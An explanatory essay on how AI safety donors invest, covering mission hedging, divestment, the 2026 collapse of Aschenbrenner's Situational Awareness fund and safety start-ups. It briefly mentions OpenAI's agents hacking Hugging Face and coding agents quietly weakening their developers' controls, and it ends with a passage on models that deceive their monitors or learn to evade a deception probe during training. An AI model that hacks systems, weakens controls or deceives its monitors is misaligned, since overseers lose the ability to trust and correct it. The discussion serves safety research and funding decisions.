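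The donor's utility depends on wealth *W* and the level of AI progress *b*:

*U* = *b* × *W*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, which is greater than 1, measures aversion to risk. When γ is 2, the formula becomes −*b*/*W*. An extra dollar is then worth *b*/*W*², so doubling AI progress doubles the value of that dollar.

The best share to put in the hedge is simplest to calculate for a bet on AI companies against the rest of the market, with an expected return of zero and no correlation with the diversified portfolio. It is

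ρ × σ(AI progress) / (γ × σ(hedge))

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress, and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly changes. With a correlation of 0.2, volatilities of 15 percent for AI progress and 25 percent for the hedge, and γ equal to 2, the donor should put 6 percent of their wealth into the hedge. Over the range of inputs that Dickens thought reasonable for AI, the best share ran from 5 to 24 percent.

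Dickens also found that the same donor should put between 296 and 538 percent of their wealth into the diversified portfolio. This requires leverage, which means investing borrowed money as well as one's own. Hardly any effective altruists used leverage, so he asked how they should invest their next dollar. Under most of his assumptions, a leveraged diversified portfolio was a better choice than the hedge.

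The reason is that a diversified portfolio has low risk, so a donor can borrow a lot to buy more of it. Dickens compared investments at a volatility of 30 percent. At that level, by his figures, the global market portfolio, a mix of the world's shares and bonds, should return 12 percent a year, while AI stocks with the ordinary return of the American market should return only about 8. With a correlation of 0.2 and AI progress at 15 percent volatility, the match between money and need is worth only about another 0.9 points a year (0.2 × 0.15 × 0.30). The hedge doesn't have to close the whole gap, because the donor already holds plenty of the diversified portfolio and gains some safety from owning something different. Even so, it usually fell short:

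| Yearly volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the hedge beats the global market portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

Dickens estimated the volatility of AI progress at between 4 and 20 percent, using industry revenues, benchmark scores and forecasts of when general AI would arrive. He found that semiconductor shares were only weakly correlated with benchmark progress, at 0.17, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. He thought a carefully built hedge could reach a correlation of 0.5 at most. Even on optimistic estimates, the hedge did worse than a portfolio tilted towards the kinds of shares that have historically beaten the market.

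The alternative, a well-diversified portfolio with leverage, is also dangerous. Dickens calculated that at 30 percent volatility, such a portfolio would have lost about 85 percent of its value in the Great Depression and about 70 percent in 2008.

Several changes to the assumptions would reverse his result:

- The donor can't borrow, or won't. Most of the diversified portfolio's lead comes from leverage.
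- Borrowing costs more. Dickens assumed 2 percent. At 5 percent, a donor gains nothing by borrowing to buy a portfolio that returns 5 percent, although higher interest rates would in time raise the portfolio's return as well.
- AI progress becomes much more volatile well before AI transforms the world, which leaves time to sell the shares and spend the money.
- The value of a dollar rises faster than AI progress does. Dickens knew of no convincing formula with this property, but admitted that he had "basically made up" his own.
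- AI shares beat the market.

The assumption about need could also be wrong in the other direction. Dickens compared safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AI arrives soon, fewer draws remain, so someone else is less likely to have found a given idea in time. But very fast progress may leave no chance of finishing the research, which would make an extra dollar worth less. In another version of the model, the donor's money simply grows until transformative AI arrives. In that version, hedging did worse for every reasonable set of inputs, though only narrowly in the most favourable cases.

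Dickens put a 70 percent probability on his conclusion. He had earlier been more optimistic about hedges and thought a correlation as high as 0.9 was plausible. But his data on AI progress end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and he noted that AI did not yet drive the share prices of companies like Google. Chipmakers now depend far more on AI, so their correlation with the AI industry is probably higher than the one he measured. It is less certain that the danger rises when the industry does well.

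### Need and underpricing

People who recommend AI stocks to safety donors often conflate the claim that money will do more good if AI advances quickly with the claim that AI stocks are too cheap because AI will advance faster than investors expect.

The claims are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same portfolio. In the example, a donor who thinks a dollar is equally useful in both worlds, but gives fast progress a 75 percent chance, also puts 62.5 percent into AI stock, because odds of three to one have the same effect on the split as a threefold need. But this donor expects each dollar in AI stock to become about $1.58, whereas the hedger expects $1.15 and knowingly gives up some return. Someone who buys because the shares are cheap should also sell once they reach a fair price, while a hedger should still keep some.

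The second claim can strengthen the case much more. Even with a weak hedge and 10 percent volatility in AI progress, Dickens found that AI stocks needed to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global market portfolio. To be a better choice than his preferred portfolio, they needed to beat the market by 3 to 10 points a year. He took no strong position on whether they would.

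An investor who is right that the market undervalues AI will profit only if the gains go to companies that are already listed, rather than to later start-ups or to customers who enjoy cheap AI. Someone who foresaw the importance of operating systems in the 1960s couldn't have bought shares in Microsoft or Apple, because both were founded in the 1970s. Other investors must also reach the same view before the money stops being useful.

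The record up to mid-2026 looked good for people who had taken the bet. According to Austin Smith (2026), in *AIQ Turned $10,000 Into $13,400 in Six Months*, a fund of AI and technology shares had gained 34 percent that year by early June, against 11 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Then prices fell. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, and Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, give closing levels for the main American index of chip shares. An investor's result by December 4 depended almost entirely on when they had bought:

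| Bought at the close on | Level of the chip index | Gain or loss by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last trading day of 2025 | 7,083 | +32% |
| April 23, 2026 | 10,079 | −7% |
| June 22, 2026 (the peak) | 14,635 | −36% |
| Last trading day of September 2026 | 12,629 | −26% |
| October 30, 2026 | 10,689 | −12% |

The S&P 500 gained less than 7 percent over the whole period, so chip shares were still 25 points ahead for the year. This is weak evidence that they were underpriced. Chip shares lost more than 12 percent on one day in November, and for an asset this volatile, a lead of that size in a single year could easily be luck.

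The result is stronger over a longer period, as the chip index rose about 26-fold between the end of August 2008 and December 2026, or nearly 20 percent a year before dividends. But anyone who picks chipmakers for this test today already knows that they did well. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars 2026) cites research on about 26,000 American shares since 1926. The research found that most of them earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and that 4 percent of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

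The fall doesn't refute the claim either, because its supporters expect the gains to come over many years. But it matters to a donor who has promised grants, since anyone who bought at the peak to pay for safety work in December had about a third less to give.

### Whether AI shares rise with the danger

Mission hedging can fail even if AI companies eventually make a lot of money. A short forum post, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that safety work needs money most in scenarios where advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in those scenarios. Based on the technical evidence, the post rejects the reply that a collapse would more likely mean AI had fallen short of expectations.

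Suppose that in a quarter of the fast worlds in the worked example, AI stock falls to $0.30 anyway, perhaps because of an accident or an emergency law. The best share to hold in AI stock then drops from 62.5 percent to about 9 percent. If the stock falls in more than about 29 percent of the fast worlds, the donor should hold none.

The falls of 2026 fit both views. The chip index lost 20.6 percent in July, the month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Whatever caused the fall, donors who relied on chip shares had less to give just as the case for safety work became stronger. The crash of November 5 was closer to what a hedger would want. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) linked it to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, and to worries about financing and returns. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction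 could put at risk about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028. If fewer data centres mean slower AI, the shares fell partly because the danger was further off.

### Donors who already own AI companies

The right amount of hedging depends on the combined holdings of all the donors to a cause. Dickens assumed that almost nobody was hedging AI, which was reasonable in 2022, but much of AI safety donors' wealth now depends on the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

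Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that they should diversify. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026. He writes that if AI valuations crash, most of the effective altruism movement's funding will crash with them, "and a philanthropic dollar will be worth the most at exactly that moment". He is writing about all the movement's causes, including global health, which needs as much money after an AI crash as before it.

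This seems to contradict the premise of mission hedging, but the two can be reconciled for AI safety alone. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is the need divided by the money already available. Suppose that all other safety donors hold only AI stock. Each dollar they started with becomes $2.00 in the fast world and $0.30 in the slow one. The need is three times as great in the fast world, but an extra dollar is worth only 1.5 there (3 / 2), compared with 3.3 in the slow world (1 / 0.3). A new donor therefore does more good by having money in the slow world.

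A crash could also do damage that the arithmetic doesn't include. Safety groups might have to cut staff whom they couldn't easily rehire. The public might dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for a bubble, which would make it harder to pass laws on AI. Less investment in AI would probably delay the most dangerous systems and give researchers more time, but a group with a few months' reserves might not survive long enough to use it.

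Much of the field's money is now tied to AI companies, which gives a donor without AI wealth a reason not to buy AI stock as a hedge. The reason is even stronger for an employee whose savings are all in one AI company's shares, although a lockup may prevent them from selling.

### "Divest!"

Some effective altruists think safety donors shouldn't own shares in AI companies, whatever the effect on their budgets. In one forum debate, a member wrote "Divest!" and compared safety donors who hold AI shares to climate donors who hold oil shares. The member worried mainly that ownership would affect donors' judgement. Donors might support a pause in AI development if they thought it possible, but might find it easier to think it impossible while their shares were rising.

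Another member suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, so that the owner can't profit personally. But someone who looks forward to donating a billion dollars would still have a reason to want AI companies to succeed. Shorting AI shares, or betting that they will fall, would replace this bias with the opposite one. Coefficient Giving's default of passing its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation deals with the problem more thoroughly, but it gives up any hedge for safety work.

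Divesting could be expensive. One defender of AI shares imagined AI companies growing from 5 percent of the stock market to more than half. AI shares would then have done at least ten times as well as the index, and a donor who had held only the index would have less than a tenth as much to give as one who had held AI shares. The defender shared the worry about bias but doubted that it could cancel out a tenfold gain. That may be right for a private donor who only pays for research. It is less convincing for people whose main contribution is public criticism of AI companies, because money can't restore their credibility if the audience thinks their shares influence what they say.

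Roth Tran treats such costs as part of the decision. A foundation may lose donations because of the stocks it owns, or its managers may dislike owning them. She found that 64 percent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most had no outside donors to offend. Most safety organisations, however, depend on outside donors. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and said she wasn't arguing against divestment in general.

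### What buying a share does for the company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that investing in AI to give more away later is a bad bet and that it speeds up the technology. A reader quoted him in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). The first objection is about when to donate, while the second depends on whether buying a company's shares helps the company.

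Buying a listed share can help the company only by raising the share price. A higher price makes it easier for the company to raise money and gives managers who own shares more reason to expand. The obvious reason to doubt this effect is that when a donor's purchase lifts the price slightly above what large funds think the share is worth, they sell, and the price goes back down.

The evidence Roth Tran reviews suggests the effect is real but small. When a company joins the S&P 500, many funds have to buy its shares, which raises the price by up to about 3 percent. Studies differ on whether the boycott of companies operating in apartheid South Africa lowered share prices at all. Even when prices move, companies seem to change their investment only a little unless their business prospects have changed too. Robert Heinkel and colleagues calculated that environmentally minded investors would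 need to account for at least 20 percent of all investment in polluting companies before those companies cleaned up.

If the same threshold applied to a chipmaker worth $3 trillion, donors would have to control $600 billion of its shares, about 375 times what philanthropists are expected to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026. By this measure, a safety donor's purchase or sale hardly matters to the company. But Dickens cites an analysis by Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher, which suggested that divestment works somewhat well. Dickens also cites an unpublished calculation by Jonathan Harris, who studies investing for philanthropists, which found a positive but negligible effect.

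The reply is weaker for some AI companies than for others. Research that Roth Tran cites found that companies that depend on selling shares for funding respond more to their share price. A chipmaker with large profits can pay for its own expansion, but a young company that builds data centres has to keep raising money from investors. Reuters reported that during the November crash, the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record. A donor who buys newly issued shares in such a company gives it money directly, as the early investors in Anthropic did.

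Roth Tran suggests that a foundation with this worry could invest in a company that profits from the problem but can't make it worse. An anti-smoking charity could own shares in a maker of medical devices for smokers instead of a tobacco company. An equivalent for AI is hard to find, because most companies whose profits closely follow AI progress also supply something that AI developers need.

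## A hedge fund built on AI forecasts: Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought investors were underestimating AI, and in 2024 he started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to profit from their mistake. A hedge fund is a private investment firm that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Situational Awareness lost two thirds of its value in July 2026.

Aschenbrenner came from the same community as many of the donors in earlier sections. He left Germany for Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner co-founded Columbia's effective altruism group and then worked at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people.

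OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He says he had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers, and that this was normal at the company. He thinks the real reason was his memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

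Two months later Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. AI models had improved steadily as labs gave them more data and computing power. He projected this trend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people, and then to superintelligence. He thought only a few hundred people saw this coming and compared them to those who understood early in 2020 how fast COVID would spread.

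He launched the fund with Carl Shulman, who had argued in 2012 that donors should take bigger career risks. Shulman, who had worked at one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, became the fund's director of research. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, also invested. Reports of the starting capital range from just over $100 million (Faisal 2026, *AI Is Now Building Itself*) to about $225 million (The Next Web, *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*).

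The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips, memory, electricity and data centres. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) found that the fund's largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also owned shares in several Bitcoin mining companies, whose sites already had the electricity that AI computing needs. It bet against software companies such as Adobe, which it expected AI to hurt. It held a private stake in Anthropic, bought in February 2025 when the company was worth $61.5 billion.

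The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, it finished that year up about 200 percent, then gained about 270 percent in the first five months of 2026. By the end of June it was up 439 percent for the year, so it must have gained about 46 percent in June alone.

### What the founders have said about giving

Press coverage of the fund mentions no promise by Aschenbrenner or Shulman to donate their profits, and no grant from the fund to a safety group. Hedgeweek reports that Aschenbrenner described the fund as both an investment firm and an intellectual hub for AI. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change", meaning it would give Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance.

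Either man may donate privately. Aschenbrenner has almost all of his net worth in the fund, according to a spokesperson, so his gifts could one day be large. But much of the profit belongs to outside investors, including company founders, family offices and university-style endowments. Situational Awareness is therefore best described as a commercial hedge fund run by people from the AI safety world. Effective altruists often excuse a morally doubtful way of making money because the earner gives it away, but so far they have no basis for excusing this fund that way.

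### How a margin call works

A leveraged fund with $1 of capital that borrows $3 can buy $4 of shares. If the shares rise 10 percent, the fund makes 40 cents, a 40 percent return on its capital before interest.

If the shares fall by 20 percent, they are worth $3.20. The fund still owes $3, so it has only $0.20 of capital, and its exposure has risen from four times its capital to sixteen times. Its lenders, who hold the shares as collateral, now issue a margin call, which is a demand that the fund provide more collateral or reduce its borrowing. To return to an exposure of four times its capital, the fund can keep only $0.80 of shares, so it must sell $2.40 of them and use the money to repay debt.

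| Fall in share prices | Shares now worth | Capital left | Exposure | Sales needed to return to fourfold exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.80 | $0.80 | 4.75 times | $0.60 |
| 10% | $3.60 | $0.60 | 6 times | $1.20 |
| 15% | $3.40 | $0.40 | 8.5 times | $1.80 |
| 20% | $3.20 | $0.20 | 16 times | $2.40 |
| 25% | $3.00 | nothing | no limit | everything |

The table is calculated as if the fund could sell at the market price, but a large fund in a hurry usually can't. If it has to accept 10 percent less for the $2.40 of shares, it loses $0.24, which is more than its remaining capital. Its sales also push prices down further, which can trigger the next margin call.

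### July 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital in his bets on memory and data centre companies. That month, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Shares in the memory makers SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30 percent, and the bets against software companies lost money too. 胡 (2026), in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*, a profile for Tencent News, points out that the several industries that had made the portfolio look diversified all depended on technology companies continuing to spend more on computing power.

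At least one of the fund's prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their shares, had already put the fund on a watch list and asked it for more collateral several times over the previous year. According to bitfinance's *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, the fund used four prime brokers, so each saw only part of its positions.

On July 24 Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fall was a rare chance to buy and asked them for more capital. The banks were demanding more collateral, so he sold shares to provide it, which lowered prices further. Rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it, expecting that he would have to sell.

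By Wednesday, July 29, he was trying to sell part of his Anthropic stake for $3.5 billion, but the deal fell through. He negotiated past midnight with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of his listed holdings, a portfolio of about $16 billion, for more than 10 percent below market value. He used the money to repay his lenders. In a letter to investors that day, he took full responsibility and compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The fund was down 67 percent for the month.

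The reported leverage can't have applied to the whole fund throughout July. With fourfold exposure, a 30 percent fall in its holdings would have wiped out the fund. Some of its money was in private companies, which have no daily share price, and it had been selling listed shares as prices fell.

### $24 billion or $45 billion

Reports disagree about how large the fund was before the crash. The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* repeats an early report by the broadcaster CNBC that the fund managed about $24 billion. A later CNBC article, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), gives a peak of $45 billion. Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels* attributes the higher figure to a person familiar with the fund, who said the fund had reached that size by early July, before the losses.

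The size of the loss suggests that $45 billion is closer to the investors' capital at the peak, including their gains. The fund told investors that it had lost an estimated $30 billion in July, according to *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). A fund with $24 billion of capital couldn't have lost that much and survived. If $30 billion was 67 percent of the capital, the total was about $45 billion. The $24 billion figure was probably an older count, because the fund had passed $20 billion by about the end of May, and its 46 percent gain in June would have taken it to at least $29 billion.

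One loose end remains. A 67 percent loss would have left about $15 billion, but most reports say that about $10 billion survived.

The fund had a little over $4 billion at the start of 2026, and a 439 percent gain would have turned that into about $22 billion. If it really reached $45 billion, about half must have come from money that investors added during the year and the gains on that money. Many of those investors therefore did much worse than the published return. An investor who joined at the start of January was still up 88.5 percent at the end of September. One who joined at the end of May had lost about half, and one who joined at the end of June had lost 65 percent.

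### After the sale

The fund soon started investing again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new $400 million bet in the first week of August. Later that month the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is the target. The fund said it would cooperate.

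At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and smaller stakes in several data centre and mining companies. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, SharonAI then fell 58 percent in October and another 11 percent in November. If the fund kept all the shares, it lost about $275 million on them, or less than 3 percent of a $10 billion fund. It also held call options, which pay out if a share rises above a set price and can easily become worthless if the share price falls. The filing doesn't show whether the fund sold anything before the fall, and its overall results for October and November aren't public.

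Anthropic's listing in November helped the fund. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put its stake in Anthropic at about $5 billion just before the listing, roughly half of the fund's assets. The article also reported that Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing and a new fundraising round in 2027.

His November 24 letter to investors was more cautious. It reported the 65 percent loss for the third quarter, slightly smaller than July's because the fund recovered a little in August and September. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund had stopped borrowing and betting against shares, was taking no new money for now, and was looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". He had similarly told a podcast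 host in 2024 that one of his most important tasks was to make sure the fund didn't blow up. He expects to bet against shares again one day, and possibly to borrow again at lower levels, and the limits he sets on that borrowing may be a better guide to the fund's risk than his promise.

### A warning and a sales pitch

Many AI safety researchers felt betrayed by the 2024 essay. They had argued for caution and regulation, and thought that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about existential risk "basically think he sold out". Others objected to his emphasis on beating China. A former effective altruist strategist said that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, feared that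 people who wanted to speed up AI would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner didn't share their view.

Another former OpenAI researcher said that Aschenbrenner either had stopped worrying about existential risk or was arguably being disingenuous. A third possibility is that he thinks somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever he does, and that the world is safer if the United States builds it first and guards it well. His complaints about OpenAI's security fit that view. But the view assumes, perhaps wrongly, that urging one side to hurry won't make the other side hurry too.

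Aschenbrenner's defenders say that people who make confident forecasts should act on them. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put his own money into the fund and advises it, compared him and Shulman to the few who saw the American mortgage crisis coming. Aaronson, despite his fears, thought a general or a security official might read the essay and act on it. A forecaster who invests also loses money when he is wrong, as Aschenbrenner has.

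An investor who already owns shares profits when others adopt his opinion. Aschenbrenner's November letter is very positive about Anthropic, which is one of his largest holdings, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. These interests don't make the letter wrong, but they give readers less reason to treat it as a warning from a disinterested researcher.

The fund's money probably did less to speed up AI than you might expect from its size. Most of it went to buy listed shares from other investors. The fund did put money directly into Anthropic, through a funding round, and into MatX, which designs AI chips. But Anthropic had plenty of other willing investors by 2025 and could probably have replaced the fund's money.

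Aschenbrenner is famous enough that news of his fund's purchases can move a share price, which few safety donors could do. This complicates the usual argument that one buyer hardly affects the price. In May 2026 the shares of T1 Energy, a renewable energy manufacturer, rose more than 20 percent in one session after investors learned that the fund had bought some. A trading platform also let its users copy the fund's disclosed holdings.

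The essay may have mattered more than the money, but its effect is hard to isolate. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay repackaged what people inside the labs already believed. If so, the race would have happened without it, and Aschenbrenner deserves less blame and credit than he gets.

### Testing the forecasts

The forecasts could still be right despite the July loss. Shares fell because investors doubted that the spending would pay off, and the fund collapsed because it had borrowed too much to wait for them to change their minds. The Decoder, a technology news site, similarly separates the AI thesis, which could be correct, from the fund's timing and borrowing.

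By the same reasoning, the earlier gains didn't prove the forecasts right. Leverage multiplied them, and some were probably due largely to luck. Early in 2025 the fund disclosed call options on about $459 million of Intel shares. The shares later rose after the US government and the chipmaker Nvidia bought stakes in the company, but a theory of AGI gives no reason to expect those purchases. The fund's response to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek is better evidence of skill. When DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, AI shares fell sharply. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following the company, judged that investors were overreacting, and bought.

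*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, compares the essay's predictions about infrastructure with later events, and many of them hold up well. Aschenbrenner had argued that the United States would need natural gas to power the largest AI data centres, despite the climate promises of the companies building them. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single site.

His economic predictions have been less accurate so far. Lutz reports that the US economy is on track to grow by about 3 percent in 2026, while Aschenbrenner has predicted growth of more than 10 percent. His most important forecast, that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, cannot be checked yet.

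Even a correct forecast of AI in 2028 says little about the price of a memory company in July 2026, and a borrower has to survive every month in between. The Free Press mocked Aschenbrenner for going "full Kelly", by which it meant chasing the highest return with no regard for losses. This is unfair to the Kelly rule, which limits the size of a bet so that losses can't ruin the gambler. For shares, the exposure it recommends is roughly

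(expected return − cost of borrowing) / volatility²

Fourfold exposure to a portfolio with volatility of 50 percent a year makes sense only for someone who expects the portfolio, before leverage, to beat the cost of borrowing by 100 percentage points a year (4 × 0.5²). Michael Dickens's model also supported heavy borrowing, but for a diversified portfolio with much lower volatility.

Aschenbrenner may have expected returns that high, since he said in 2024 that an investor could "maybe make 100x" if markets suddenly took AGI seriously. But the more a bettor overestimates the return, the more they will borrow if they follow the formula. Someone who held the same memory shares without borrowing would have lost about 30 percent in July, and no bank could have forced them to sell.

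## Start-ups and venture funds meant to make safety work profitable

Aschenbrenner makes money from a forecast about AI, but other founders from the same circles want to sell safety work itself: tests for dangerous abilities, tools for examining a model's internals, computer security, and software that monitors AI agents. If companies will buy these products, investors may pay to develop them, and safety work will depend less on donors.

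Eric Ho, a technology entrepreneur, made the case for for-profit safety start-ups in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* in December 2023. Based on finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that risk and compliance would account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending. Selling to that market would let safety organisations grow without being "capped by donor generosity", though he warned that any one start-up would probably fail.

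Mawby and Landes, in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, more than 100 times what donors are expected to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026. They also argue that revenue is a useful check, because a research group can spend years on the wrong problem if it keeps persuading grantmakers. Landes works for BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety and a programme for founders, and Mawby is starting a safety company, so both have a stake in the argument.

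### What customers pay for

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues that a safety product is worth building only if improving it for customers also makes the most advanced AI safer.

A bank might buy software that monitors coding agents to stop them from leaking customers' data or deleting a database. If the same software can later catch an agent that is quietly weakening its developer's controls, the bank has helped pay for research on catastrophic risk. The bank's everyday incidents also give the vendor far more data than a research group could collect alone.

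This works only if future AI resembles today's and if everyday failures resemble the dangerous ones. Hobbhahn says that people who think safety mainly needs new theory should not be convinced, and he would leave theoretical research and most governance work to nonprofits. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* also says that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

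The overlap is weakest for the failures that safety researchers fear most. A customer who loses a database will complain, but no one will know to complain when a model successfully deceives its monitor, so a vendor could get worse at catching deception without losing sales.

Customers may also want something other than safety work. Hobbhahn describes a company that sells safety tests to AI labs and then finds that the labs will pay more for capability tests or for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards for success. The founders can tell themselves that the extra revenue will pay for more safety work later. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and worries about his own motivated reasoning.

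One commenter thought founders should worry less, since they could first build whatever sells and then return to safety with more capital and a large team. That may be good business advice, but Hobbhahn distrusts this reasoning, and investors who backed the first product may not want to fund the second.

A reader of Mawby and Landes's essay objected that AI's mistakes do a lot to slow its development, so a start-up that fixes them speeds it up. A defender of the essay replied that labs race for money and national security, whether or not safety research gives them an excuse. But if good monitoring persuades banks to use more agents, the companies that build those agents earn more.

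### Investors who specialise in safety

Several funds and accelerators now back such companies. When Apollo Research (2026) changed from a nonprofit into a company in January 2026, the venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Juniper Ventures, SAIF and Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Macroscopic also gives to nonprofits, so it can choose between making a grant and buying shares.

Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration so that founders can put off choosing between a company and a nonprofit. The money would become equity if they started a company or a donation if they started a nonprofit. He names Entrepreneur First's def/acc, 50Y's 5050, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab as programmes that come close to this. The arrangement would at least let founders find out if their research has no honest business model before they owe investors a return.

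For a donor, how an investment compares with a grant depends on how much of the company's work lowers catastrophic risk. A $1 million grant to a safety group funds $1 million of safety work. If a company spends a fifth of its budget on such work, a $1 million investment in it funds $200,000 of safety work now, and the donor can give away any proceeds later.

| Average proceeds from a $1 million investment | Total safety work |
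|---|---|
| $0 | $0.2 million |
| $500,000 | $0.7 million |
| $800,000 | $1.0 million |
| $2 million | $2.2 million |

The table counts later grants as equal to present ones, which overstates their value if dangerous AI arrives before the donor can sell. It also assumes that the company would otherwise have had less money. Investors offered Apollo more than it wanted to raise, so another dollar from a safety fund would probably have replaced one from someone else. In that case, as with Tallinn's stake in Anthropic, the fund affects who owns the company more than how much it can spend.

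### Irregular

Security testing is one of the easier kinds of safety work to sell, because AI labs have commercial and safety reasons to learn whether their models can break into computers. Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests whether models can get past antivirus software or carry out attacks on their own, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it, Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*.

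In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million of investment and annual revenue in the millions (Irregular, 2025). The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint led the funding, which shows that a company that secures AI models can attract ordinary investors. A source told Brandom (2025) that the deal valued Irregular at $450 million. If its revenue was below $10 million, the valuation was more than 45 times annual sales, so investors must expect a market much larger than a few AI labs.

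Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* notes that OpenAI cited Irregular's tests in the safety documents it published with o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic and the British government also use Irregular's SOLVE framework. Sequoia has an interest in praising the company, but readers can check the citations.

### Goodfire

Ho followed his own advice in 2024 by co-founding Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. His co-founder Tom McGrath had left Google that March to make interpretability "useful", according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors.

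Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, and $50 million in April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, with Juniper Ventures among the investors. That round was more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

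Only part of the money pays for safety work. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre, as partners. It also describes a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire found by studying a biological AI model. This work is valuable but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Goodfire's work with models from Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, is more relevant to that risk. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested ways to remove it without losing the other benefits of training.

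Safety researchers disagree most about Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training. Suppose a developer has a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and rewards the model whenever the probe finds none. The model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way that the probe misses. The probe's reading would be the same in both cases, so critics want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

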